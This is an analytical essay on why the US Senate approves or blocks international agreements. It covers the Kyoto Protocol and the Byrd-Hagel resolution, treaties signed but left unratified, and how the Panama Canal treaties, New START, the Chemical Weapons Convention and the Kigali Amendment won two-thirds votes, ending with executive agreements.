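In October 1997, Clinton had announced a negotiating target of keeping average American emissions from 2008 to 2012 no higher than in 1990. The European Union wanted a cut of 15 percent below 1990 levels, and developing countries wanted an eventual cut of 30 percent. The American delegation held to Clinton's figure until Vice President Al Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it to show more flexibility. It then accepted a cut of 7 percent. One German later told Hovi and colleagues that the Europeans had concluded from Gore's intervention that they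 could have a deal on their own terms.

By the administration's reckoning, the new target was milder than it looked. Three of the six gases had a later base year, and countries could claim credit for carbon that their forests and land absorbed, so officials put the real cut at about 3 percent. In a January 1998 speech, Byrd complained that they had not shown how they calculated this figure (Congressional Record, 1998). He also pointed out that emissions were rising, so even the official target meant cutting them to more than 30 percent below where they would otherwise have been.

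The Americans won a lot in return. The protocol allowed emissions trading, gave companies credit for clean projects in developing countries and let the United States buy spare allowances from Russia. Governments also agreed not to count the fuel used in multilateral military operations under the United Nations. Iraq objected to this exemption and could have blocked it, since the conference worked by consensus, but the chairman brought down his gavel after the Iraqi delegates had left the room. A Washington Post article that Byrd added to the record suggested that the administration may have sought the exemption to deprive Republican critics of an argument. If so, it fits Putnam's expectation that negotiators will seek narrow concessions that help them against particular opponents at home.

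But developing countries refused to accept binding limits, China outright. They argued that rich countries had produced most of the past emissions and could better afford to act. Their refusal meant that the protocol failed the Senate's test. Bang, Hovi and Sprinz argue in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements* that the 7 percent target left little doubt that the Senate would find the protocol unacceptable. This gives too much weight to Gore's decision, which made the treaty more expensive. A treaty that held the United States to 1990 levels and set no limits for China would also have violated the resolution.

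### Signed but never submitted

Days after the conference ended, Byrd wrote to Clinton to praise the negotiators and ask him not to sign yet. In his January speech, he told the Senate that the protocol had "virtually no chance" of winning a two-thirds vote, and that Clinton agreed. Byrd worried that developing countries would take an American signature to mean that the tough talk was over and would hold out more stubbornly.

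The administration hoped to fix the treaty afterwards by persuading developing countries to limit their emissions. Officials tried to interest several of them, including China, in voluntary targets that would adjust to economic conditions, but had no immediate success. Then, at the next climate conference in November 1998, President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would voluntarily accept a binding target. The United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. American advisers spent much of the following year helping Argentina design a target based on emissions per unit of economic output. But Argentina alone could not satisfy senators who had been talking about China and India. One American told Hovi and colleagues that the White House might have persuaded a few senators, though never enough, and that there was no point in sending them the treaty without commitments from major developing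 countries.

George W. Bush campaigned against the protocol in 2000 but promised legislation to limit carbon dioxide. In March 2001 he rejected the protocol and abandoned the promise. His reasons closely followed the Byrd-Hagel conditions. He wrote that the protocol exempted 80 percent of the world and would seriously harm the U.S. economy, and he cited the Senate's 95-to-0 vote. Several world leaders reacted with shock, although the Senate had voted almost four years earlier.

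The United States has never withdrawn its signature, but ratifying the protocol now would not bind it to any emission limits, because the protocol's last targets expired at the end of 2020.

### What 26 participants and observers remembered

Hovi and colleagues interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans, mostly in 2008, about why the United States had stayed out of the protocol. The interviewees had taken part in the climate talks or watched them closely, and they included members of each country's Kyoto delegation. The interviewers began with open questions, then read out three prepared explanations and asked for comments.

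Each explanation drops one of three assumptions behind the prediction that negotiators will conclude only treaties that every country can ratify. The assumptions are that negotiators know one another's win-sets, judge an agreement only on its own merits, and want only what their constituents want.

One possible explanation is that foreign delegations did not know the American win-set and thought the Senate was bluffing. Byrd said in 2003 that the resolution was meant to strengthen the American negotiating position by letting negotiators point to Congress looking over their shoulders. Many interviewees found some truth in this explanation. One German recalled that Europeans generally believed a determined president could override the Senate. Another said that governments routinely ignore parliamentary resolutions. A third had found it hard to tell whether American hints of trouble with ratification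 were real or part of a poker game. A Norwegian said his side knew about the resolution but assumed that Clinton and Gore were experienced enough to know what they could get through the Senate.

Senators gave up nothing by voting for the resolution, so by Kibris's reasoning foreign governments had some reason to discount it. But 95 senators voted for it, and 34 are enough to defeat a treaty, so a foreign government could suspect that most of the 95 were exaggerating their opposition and still expect the treaty to fail. One American interviewee said that delegations who missed this could not have understood the American system. Several other interviewees doubted that anyone had expected the Senate to approve the treaty.

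If the European negotiators were looking beyond the merits of the agreement itself, they may have understood the Senate well enough and still preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. They could have seen Kyoto as the first step in a long process that the Americans would eventually join. Only the Germans gave this explanation notable support. Their ministers had to face environmentally minded voters, and one German said they would have been in big trouble if they had come home with something much weaker. Another pointed out that the protocol could take effect under its own rules without the United States.

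Most interviewees did not believe there had been such a plan. A Norwegian remembered every major delegation preferring a weak treaty with the Americans to a strong one without them. An American thought the Europeans would not have conceded so much, including emissions trading, if they had been content to see the United States leave. Another Norwegian recalled that most delegates had expected the protocol to collapse without the Americans, and that the EU's decision to carry on in 2001 was a big surprise. Two interviewees said the argument about long-term benefits had become popular only after Bush's decision, largely as a way of making the best of it. That objection is particularly damaging because it also explains how people could remember a plan that had not existed.

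The best-supported explanation allows that leaders may have goals their constituents don't share. On this view, Clinton and Gore had given up on Senate approval before Kyoto and wanted an agreement that made them look good on climate, without committing the country to costly cuts. A German called this cynical but very close to what had happened. Some of the strongest support came from people who had worked for Clinton. One former State Department official said that the administration had no strategy for getting the protocol through the Senate, and that it suited Clinton to sign and let Congress take the blame. Another said that Clinton wasn't thinking about sending it to the Senate at all. Others mentioned Gore's environmental legacy and his plan to run for president in 2000.

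This explanation also drew the harshest criticism. A German who had known Gore for ten years by 1997 was sure that Gore wanted a real result and hoped to persuade his former Senate colleagues. The administration was still looking for a version it could ratify at a conference in The Hague in November 2000. It had also set up a White House task force that consulted industry and held events to persuade the public. One American saw no political advantage in signing and thought Clinton had done it because he believed it was right.

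Another problem with the idea that Clinton wanted to blame the Republicans is that he could have done so more effectively by submitting the protocol and making them vote it down. A German interviewee suggested that the Monica Lewinsky scandal had made it hard for him to approach the Senate. A simpler reason for not submitting the protocol is that all 41 Democrats who voted on the Byrd-Hagel resolution had supported it, so a vote on the protocol would have embarrassed his own party.

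Hovi and colleagues conclude that the explanation based on Clinton and Gore's motives received somewhat more support than the idea that delegations suspected a bluff. The idea that Europeans preferred to go ahead alone received considerably less support than either. The Norwegians favoured the bluff explanation, while the Germans and Americans favoured the one about Clinton and Gore.

This ranking is the researchers' overall impression, not a tally. They found their interviewees through recommendations, and reading explanations aloud to them may have influenced their answers. Nobody from a developing country took part, although those countries' refusal was half the problem. The Germans and Norwegians could reliably report what their own delegations believed but could only infer what Clinton wanted. By 2008, everyone also knew the outcome, and Gore had won a Nobel Peace Prize.

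The two better-supported explanations are compatible, because one concerns what foreign governments believed and the other what American leaders wanted. European misjudgement may help explain why other countries conceded so much to the United States, but it cannot explain why Clinton signed, since he knew the Senate's position at first hand.

At Kyoto, the United States fought for emissions trading, Russian allowances and a military exemption. It had little reason to do so if it never expected to be bound, which counts against the most cynical reading of Clinton's motives. A former Environmental Protection Agency official said that Clinton did not intend to follow through in the short term, but that people in the administration believed having a treaty in place would make a later agreement with the Senate easier. This account fits the bargaining better. If that is right, Clinton could be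 sincere about the climate and still sign a treaty he knew he could not ratify.

### Eleven agreements signed and left unratified

Kyoto was one of 11 major environmental agreements that American presidents signed between 1989 and 2011 but the country had not ratified by May 2012. Bang and colleagues found that seven had stalled in the Senate and presidents had never submitted the other four. Environmental treaties used to be easier to ratify. Nine of the ten environmental treaties then waiting in the Senate dated from 1990 or later, compared with 12 of the 22 on other subjects. Before 1990 the United States often had stricter environmental laws than its partners, so a treaty could spread American rules abroad without requiring much of Congress. Many later treaties required new and controversial laws at home.

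The article explains the stalled treaties and the unsubmitted ones differently. For the stalled ones, it keeps Putnam's idea that leaders misjudge their legislatures, but argues that this can explain a failure only when support falls slightly short. A president may easily be wrong about three or four senators but is unlikely to be wrong about thirty. A treaty needs 67 senators, and implementing legislation needs 60 senators to end debate and 218 members of the House. Loose party discipline and delaying tactics make close counts hard to predict, but Kyoto never came close to having enough support.

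For treaties like Kyoto, Bang and colleagues point to the president's fixed term. A president who suffers a major defeat in Congress stays in office, whereas a prime minister who loses the support of parliament may not. By signing, a president can please voters who care about the issue, improve his standing abroad or leave something for a successor to take up, and he gets most of these benefits even if the Senate never approves the treaty.

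This is plausible, but the article does not compare presidents with prime ministers or measure what any president gained. A fixed term is probably not essential, since Jean Chrétien may have had a similar motive to Clinton's when he ratified Kyoto for Canada. Under Canada's rules, the promise became binding before it failed.

In *Signed but not ratified*, Bang compared three treaties, on climate, biodiversity and toxic chemicals, to see why presidents sign treaties that the Senate does not approve. She asked whether elections and divided government were the cause, since a president may sign under one Congress and face a different one later. She concluded that the more common reason was that presidents had overestimated their chances of putting together a compromise.

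The Convention on Biological Diversity is her best case. Clinton signed it in June 1993, a year after George H. W. Bush had refused to, and Democrats held 56 seats in the Senate. The big biotechnology companies had worried that they would have to share profits and knowledge with the countries where they found useful plants. But parallel trade talks were producing strong protection for their patents, and several of the companies publicly supported the treaty. In June 1994 the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 16 votes to 3, with seven understandings attached.

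Farmers and ranchers then flooded Senate offices with calls and faxes. They feared that the convention would lead to tighter limits on how they could use their land, as they felt the Endangered Species Act already had. In August, Bob Dole and 34 other Republicans announced that they would vote no, one more than needed to defeat the treaty if every senator voted, and the majority leader cancelled the vote. The administration gave written assurances that the convention would not restrict private property, but these changed no minds, and the Senate has not debated ratification since. All of this happened within one Congress and under one party. The administration had satisfied the industry it was focused on but had overlooked farming and ranching.

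The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lasting toxic chemicals, stalled in Congress over the legislation needed to carry it out. George W. Bush's administration signed it in 2001, and both he and Obama wanted to ratify it. The convention lets its members add new chemicals to the list as evidence accumulates. American law required regulators to prove an unreasonable risk before restricting a chemical, so Congress had to decide what would happen when the international list grew. Democrats generally wanted the United States to follow the list, and Republicans wanted the American regulator to weigh costs and benefits first. Rival bills appeared from 2002 onwards, under both divided and unified government, but none that Bang describes reached a floor vote in either chamber.

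On climate, she emphasises a split among Democrats. In 2003, ten Democrats from states such as West Virginia, Louisiana and Michigan voted against a bill to cap emissions. After the 2008 election, the party controlled the White House and both chambers. The House passed a climate bill in June 2009, and three senators spent eight months negotiating a Senate version. They included a provision protecting coal-burning utilities to satisfy one colleague and another protecting farmers to satisfy a second, but could not find 60 votes.

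This is good evidence that a change of party control would not have saved these treaties, but weaker evidence of what presidents were thinking when they signed. Bang infers that they misjudged the chances of compromise largely from the lack of one, and since all three treaties failed, there is no success to compare them with. Misjudgement fits the biodiversity treaty, where Clinton sought a vote and came close, but not Kyoto, where he never sought one.

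The United States has still not ratified any of the three. A treaty can also stall after the Senate approves it, if Congress doesn't pass the legislation needed to carry it out. The United States signed the Basel Convention on trade in hazardous waste in 1990, and the Senate consented to it in 1992. Congress never passed that legislation, so the United States is still not a party.

### Wilson's veto and Clinton's signature

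Woodrow Wilson, by contrast, blocked a version of the Treaty of Versailles that could have passed, by Putnam's account. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had drafted reservations that limited American obligations to the new League of Nations, above all the duty to defend other members' territory. Wilson thought they gutted the treaty, so in November 1919 he urged Democrats to vote against the version that contained them, and most did.

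When that version came up again in March 1920, 21 Democrats defied him and voted yes. Another 23 stayed loyal and voted no, as did 12 Republicans who opposed the League in any form. The treaty fell seven votes short, so it would have passed if seven of the loyal Democrats had switched. The Allies would probably have accepted the reservations. Viscount Grey, until recently Britain's envoy in Washington, had written to The Times in January that American membership on Lodge's terms was better than none. If the treaty had passed, Wilson could still have refused to ratify it, as Taft had done with his arbitration treaties.

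Putnam's theory can account for Wilson, whose own aims acted as an additional veto. Clinton's aims instead led the United States to sign an agreement outside its win-set. Adding veto players cannot explain that signature, because vetoes can only block agreements. A leader would sign such an agreement only if the signature benefits the leader even when ratification fails.

Kyoto is also hard to classify as involuntary defection. Clinton could not get the Senate to ratify the treaty, which fits the definition, but he knew that when he signed. He also had not lied about it, since the resolution was public and his officials had raised it in the talks. Other governments needed to know whether he would try to change senators' minds, but they could not tell from his signature.

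Explanations based on a leader's private aims are hard to test, because a president may want votes, a legacy or a clear conscience, and one of these will fit almost anything he does. Hovi and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that leaders have no preferences of their own, but the theory rules out much less without that assumption. A private aim is a useful explanation only if there is evidence for it other than the signature it is supposed to explain. A president who means to ratify will usually recruit sponsors in the Senate, offer conditions to doubters and start work on the implementing legislation. Clinton's officials did some of this for the biodiversity treaty. For Kyoto they concentrated on developing countries, and Byrd's warning that the Senate would refuse had been public for more than nine months when the United States signed.

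## How some treaties won two thirds of the Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty two years later both faced a hostile committee chairman, a Republican Senate and a president who started campaigning late, but only the convention passed. Failed treaties alone can't show which of their problems were fatal, so Thimm (2016), in *The United States and Multilateral Treaties*, compared treaties the United States joined with ones it stayed out of. He considers staying out the American norm, which makes the successes at least as interesting as the failures. By one count he cites, the United States had ratified 24 of the 38 United Nations treaties that more than half the world's states had joined, or 63 percent. The global average was 76 percent, and the figure for the G8 countries was 93 percent.

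These figures combine treaties the Senate blocked with treaties no president wanted. The treaties below all had a president's support and came to a vote.

### Favours for senators: the Panama Canal

In September 1977 Carter and Panama's military ruler, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties. One would hand the canal to Panama at the end of 1999, and the other would give the United States a permanent right to defend the canal's neutrality. The Senate approved the neutrality treaty on 16 March 1978 and the transfer treaty on 18 April, both by 68 votes to 32.

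Carter won these votes almost one senator at a time. He read a semantics textbook by Senator S. I. Hayakawa of California and agreed to consult him regularly on foreign policy. Newspapers linked other votes to federal copper purchases that would help Arizona and to a desalting plant in Oklahoma. It is hard to prove that any of these favours changed a senator's vote, but Carter had only one vote to spare.

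Some senators wanted changes to the terms. Dennis DeConcini, a first-term Democrat from Arizona, insisted on a condition allowing the United States to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. Carter accepted the condition, which secured DeConcini's vote but nearly pushed the deal out of Panama's win-set. Panamanians had already approved the treaties in a plebiscite, and the condition angered them so much that Torrijos considered rejecting the treaties. Before the second vote, Senate leaders wrote a reservation disclaiming any right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs, and Torrijos accepted it.

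The canal treaties also used up goodwill that Carter needed later. Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire voted yes and lost his seat that November to a challenger who had campaigned against the treaties. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter win, but he hoped to run for president in 1980. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, reports that White House aides expected him to demand large, public concessions for supporting SALT II, the next big treaty. Baker came out against it in June 1979. The canal treaties had also added to Carter's reputation for being soft on defence.

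### New START and the $85 billion pledge

Barack Obama bargained for votes more openly. In April 2010 he and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and provided for inspections. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the American nuclear weapons complex. By mid-November he had raised this to about $85 billion.

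The money was meant to win over Jon Kyl, who had organised the opposition to the test ban. Other Republicans looked to him for guidance, and Kreps and colleagues report at least 30 exchanges between him and the administration from August 2009 to November 2010. Kyl then withdrew his support and voted no. Obama kept the funding offer in place and found another Republican sponsor in Bob Corker of Tennessee. Both Tennessee senators voted yes. The modernisation plan included a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge in their state, the kind of narrowly targeted benefit that Putnam's theory predicts.

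On 22 December 2010 the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed, with 13 Republicans in favor. The timing mattered as well as the money. The Democrats and their independent allies were about to drop from 58 seats to 53, and three of the 13 Republicans were retiring. If every senator who stayed had voted the same way in January and every new Republican had voted no, the treaty would have had 63 votes, short of two thirds.

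Unlike the modernisation programme, which has no expiry date, the treaty was to last ten years from February 2011, with a single extension of up to five years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments had not formally agreed to do so when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no new treaty was ready to replace it.

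### Conditions and a chemical industry that wanted the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons, should have been easy to ratify. Bower (2008) points out in *An Invitation to Struggle* that the Reagan and first Bush administrations had negotiated it, Bush had signed it, and American law already required the country to destroy its chemical weapons.

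The first attempt failed anyway. Clinton's officials assumed the Senate would approve the treaty, while Jesse Helms and a small conservative think tank, the Center for Security Policy, built up opposition. Then Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, expressed doubts in a letter to the majority leader, Trent Lott. The White House withdrew the treaty in September 1996, shortly before the scheduled vote.

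The Chemical Weapons Convention came back to the Senate after the 1996 election with a deadline. It needed ratification by any 65 countries and had reached that number by the end of October 1996, so it would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. Members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that its firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports, and it lobbied undecided senators.

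Industry support was particularly valuable because the treaty lets international inspectors into private factories. They make routine visits to plants that handle listed chemicals. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. Chemical companies feared for their trade secrets, so they worked with the negotiators on rules to protect them. Under "managed access", the host country can cover sensitive equipment, shut down computers and limit where inspectors take samples, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address the suspected violation in some other way.

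The Senate's resolution added its own protections in 28 conditions that the administration and Republican negotiators had agreed on. If the owner of a site refuses entry, inspectors need a warrant, and for a challenge inspection it must be a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Samples taken in the United States cannot leave the country for analysis. Other conditions capped the American contribution to the treaty's budget and preserved the military's right to use tear gas in some situations. Helms wanted five more, including one that would have delayed American ratification until Russia and several hostile states had joined. The Senate struck out all five in separate votes.

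Clinton also made concessions outside the resolution. He agreed to a reorganisation of the State Department that Helms had long wanted, and he promised Lott in writing that he would withdraw from the convention if other members used it as cover for spreading chemical weapons technology. Dole and Lott both came to support the treaty. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two thirds required, and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes.

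These concessions weakened the treaty somewhat. Congress did not pass the implementing legislation until October 1998, and inspectors did not visit an American chemical plant until 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, a right the convention does not give. Other countries could claim the same exception. But conditions are a normal part of Senate approval. Bower cites a count of 40 global treaties that presidents sent to the Senate between 1993 and 2000. By the end of 2002 the Senate had approved 31 of them, 24 with conditions.

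### Why the test ban did not get the same treatment

Clinton, Helms, Lott and the Center for Security Policy were all involved again in the fight over the test ban two years later, and Republicans still held 55 seats. Bower concludes that the main difference was presidential leadership. In 1997 Clinton raised the chemical weapons treaty in his State of the Union address, his officials lobbied individual senators, and Richard Lugar quietly won over fellow Republicans. In 1999 the White House ran no such campaign, and Lugar voted against the test ban.

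Comparing these two treaties can't show that leadership was decisive, because they differed in many other ways. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons but planned to keep its nuclear weapons indefinitely, and no nuclear industry expected to lose exports if the test ban failed.

The two attempts on the chemical weapons treaty make a better comparison, since they concerned the same text and were seven months apart. The Republicans gained two seats in the 1996 election, which made the Senate less favourable to the treaty. It still passed on the second attempt, which suggests that the campaign and the conditions won votes. But the presidential election was also over, so Republicans no longer had to worry about giving Clinton a success just before it.

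The deadline may explain much of Clinton's effort. Bower quotes a contemporary study that found he fully embraced the chemical weapons treaty only when he faced the embarrassment of missing its entry into force. Senators who voted against it also risked shutting American companies out of a system that was about to start. The test ban put no such pressure on Clinton or the Senate, because it cannot take effect unless the United States ratifies it.

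### American rules first, then a treaty

American companies had another reason to support the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The United States had banned them from most spray cans in 1978. According to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000), American producers supported a treaty because they expected further strict rules at home with or without one, and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. DuPont, the largest American producer, and the industry's lobbying group both called for international limits during the talks.

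DeSombre refutes the common claim that the Montreal Protocol was easy because substitutes for CFCs were already available. DuPont had given up its research into substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. Many of the replacements cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they were worth developing only if customers around the world had to buy them, and the treaty created that market. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988.

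The protocol also reduced how often its supporters had to return to the Senate. Two thirds of the member countries can vote to speed up the elimination of a chemical the protocol already covers, and six months after formal notice the decision binds all members, including those that voted against it. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Members used this procedure to require a complete phase-out by 1996 instead, and the Senate did not have to approve the change.

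Adding a new class of chemicals takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. A group of Republicans asked Donald Trump to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

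Congress instead passed a domestic law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Trump signed in 2020. It directed the Environmental Protection Agency to cut HFCs by 85 percent over 15 years. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* describes the act as essentially imposing the amendment's obligations before the United States had ratified it.

This changed the no-agreement outcome. American manufacturers would have to give up HFCs even if the Senate rejected the Kigali Amendment, and rejection could hurt their sales abroad. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* cites a 2018 industry report that forecast 33,000 more manufacturing jobs and $5 billion in extra exports by 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce and environmental groups both backed ratification. John Kennedy, a conservative Republican from Louisiana, defended his vote in a statement as a way to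 stop China from dumping outdated products in the American market. On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 64 needed, according to the Congressional Record. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it.

These cases fit an argument associated with DeSombre, that the United States readily joins environmental treaties that extend its own rules to other countries. In a 2000 book, DeSombre examined which American rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries the government had tried to spread abroad. The book stressed the role of regulated industries, which have good reason to want their competitors to face the same rules.

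But having the law in place first is not enough. The Senate rejected the disability convention even though it closely followed the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and, as Thimm notes, required practically no change in American policy. Home-schooling parents feared international interference in how they raised disabled children. Ranchers had similarly feared for their land under the biodiversity convention, which officials said required no new laws either. By contrast, hardly any organised group expected to lose from the Kigali Amendment, because the 2020 law had already settled who would bear the costs.

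### Why doves pay more

Arms treaties seldom have an industry supporting them, so senators depend more on their trust in the president. According to an old saying, only Richard Nixon could go to China, because nobody would suspect such a committed anti-communist of being soft. Kreps and colleagues think a dove, meaning a politician who puts less weight on military strength, could have gone too, but would have had to make more concessions to win approval. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

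In their formal model, a country divides its resources between the military and everything else. If it spends a share m on the military and its rival spends f, a politician's payoff is:

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

The first part is what remains for consumption. The fraction m / (m + f) is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing over, and g, which is high for hawks, is how much the politician cares about it.

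Suppose that each country spends 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. The rival may comply, or it may cheat and stay at 0.2. With invented values of g, the payoffs are:

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (g = 0.45) | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |
| Pivotal senator (g = 0.8) | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Hawkish president (g = 1) | 1.300 | 1.400 | 1.233 |

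In this model, the senator, the hawkish president and the dovish president all gain from a treaty if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the senator and the hawk are worse off than with no treaty, but the dove still gains because he wanted to spend less on the military anyway. The president knows whether the rival will comply, but the senator does not. The senator can therefore conclude that the treaty is safe if a hawk signs it, but not if a dove does, since a dove would gain either way.

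The dove therefore needs an endorsement from an equally well-informed legislator, usually a defence specialist and often more hawkish than the pivotal senator. The specialist may think the cuts go too deep, or may want to deny the president a victory. If the dove has nothing to trade, it can propose smaller cuts that the specialist will support, or propose larger ones without the endorsement and risk rejection. The Senate has to reject the larger cuts sometimes, because if it always approved them, a dove could get unsafe treaties through as well.

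A president can win a specialist senator's endorsement with a side payment, typically more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover. Other senators can still trust an endorsement they know the president bought, because the specialist would demand more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. A modest payment is therefore evidence that the treaty is safe, but only if the other senators can see what the president paid.

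Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of agreements as evidence. The Senate approved Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a new submarine and bomber, but Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been determined to build them anyway. Carter would have had to concede more for SALT II. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, wanted military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. On 12 December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month.

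The other pair is New START and the 2002 Moscow Treaty, in which George W. Bush and Putin agreed to reduce deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The Moscow Treaty had no inspection system of its own, and John Kerry called it flimsy. The Senate approved it by 95 votes to 0 in March 2003, and Bush gave almost nothing in return. Obama pledged $85 billion to win approval for New START, which had a similar limit.

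The pattern is clear, but it rests on only four agreements, one of which never came to a vote. Kreps and colleagues think Carter was close to winning ratification of SALT II before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Yet five days after his announcement, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him complaining that the country's military position was still slipping. New START was also more complicated than Bush's treaty, with new inspection rules to criticise, and Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008.

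The model also does not distinguish a senator who distrusts Russia from one who wants to embarrass the president, as the article acknowledges. The vote on the chemical weapons treaty suggests that partisanship matters a good deal. The treaty had come from two Republican presidents, whose support should have settled doubts about a dovish president's judgment, but 26 Republicans still voted against it when Clinton asked for their consent.

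### Reagan and the missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is probably the strongest example of a hawk's advantage. Ronald Reagan had denounced the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" and begun deploying new missiles in Western Europe in 1983. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate consented to ratification on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Helms voted against it, but few Republicans were willing to argue that Reagan was too soft on the Soviet Union.

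Reagan's main difficulty was with Democrats. His administration had recently reinterpreted the 1972 missile-defence treaty to allow more testing of new systems, and Democrats wanted to prevent him from reinterpreting this treaty too. By 72 votes to 27, the Senate added a condition that the United States would interpret the treaty according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time of the vote. A hawkish president may have to reassure doves that he will keep a treaty, though Reagan gave up little by doing so.

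The treaty had advantages besides Reagan's reputation. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Gorbachev had accepted on-site inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. A dove who negotiated the same terms might also have won Senate approval easily. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

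### What presidents can arrange and what they cannot

| Treaty | Senate vote | Votes to spare | What helped it pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Canal treaties, 1978 | 68–32 (each) | 1 | Favours and conditions | Near-rejection by Panama, lost goodwill in the Senate |
| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | 83–0 | 27 | Rules at home, industry support | Higher prices for substitutes |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | 27 | A hawkish president, favourable terms | A condition on interpretation |
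| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 7 | Conditions, industry support, a deadline | Limits on inspections, concessions to Helms |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | 95–0 | 31 | A hawkish president | No inspection system of its own |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 6 | Side payments, Republican endorsements | $85 billion in pledges |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 69–27 | 5 | A domestic law, industry support | Six years' delay |

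A president can offer favours, accept conditions and start campaigning early. Negotiators can give companies a reason to support a treaty by restricting trade with countries that stay out, as both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol do. Congress can also pass the domestic law first. That usually takes fewer Senate votes than a treaty, but the law also has to pass the House and overcome the same opponents.

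Presidents have much less control over the rest. They cannot easily gain a reputation as a hawk when a treaty needs it, and they cannot decide how a rival will behave. Gorbachev's concessions helped Reagan, and the invasion of Afghanistan ended Carter's chances of getting SALT II ratified. Whether an industry can profit from a ban is also partly luck. DeSombre attributes some of the Montreal Protocol's success to such luck, since the chemicals were few and specific and the companies that made them could also invent the substitutes.

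Approval has become harder to win, even when a president does everything possible. *Two Faces of Foreign Affairs Federalism* observes that since the late 1990s the Senate has approved almost no major treaties that are even slightly controversial. New START and the Kigali Amendment are exceptions, and each would have failed if seven of its Republican supporters had voted no.

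## Agreements made without a two-thirds vote

A president who doubts that two thirds of the Senate will approve an agreement can often make it as an executive agreement, which doesn't need that vote. According to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*, the United States concluded 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first fifty years under the Constitution, and 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. The source is a draft chapter from the American Law Institute, and judges and lawyers often consult the institute's summaries of the law. Many of these agreements dealt with routine business such as mail, but presidents have also used them to limit nuclear missiles and to join the Paris Agreement on climate change.

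### Who has to approve what

Congress can approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, and lawyers call the result a congressional-executive agreement. Congress may vote after the negotiators have finished, as it did on the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA. It may also authorize agreements in advance, as it did in a 2018 law that lets the executive branch make data-sharing agreements with foreign governments without Congress approving each one.

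A law approving an agreement needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Opponents in the Senate can usually prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it, so in practice the agreement needs 60 votes there. A president whose party holds 53 seats must find seven votes from outside it, compared with 14 for a treaty if all 100 senators vote. If only 90 vote, a treaty also needs 60.

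For trade deals, Congress has often agreed beforehand to limit debate, so the Senate does not need 60 votes to end it. The Senate passed the law approving NAFTA in November 1993 by 61 votes to 38. As a treaty, NAFTA would have needed 66 votes and failed.

A president can also make a binding agreement without a vote, using the Article II powers of the commander in chief and chief diplomat. This is called a sole executive agreement. According to Brookings (2020), presidents may use these agreements only for obligations they can meet under their own constitutional authority. For example, a president could not use one to promise to raise a tax.

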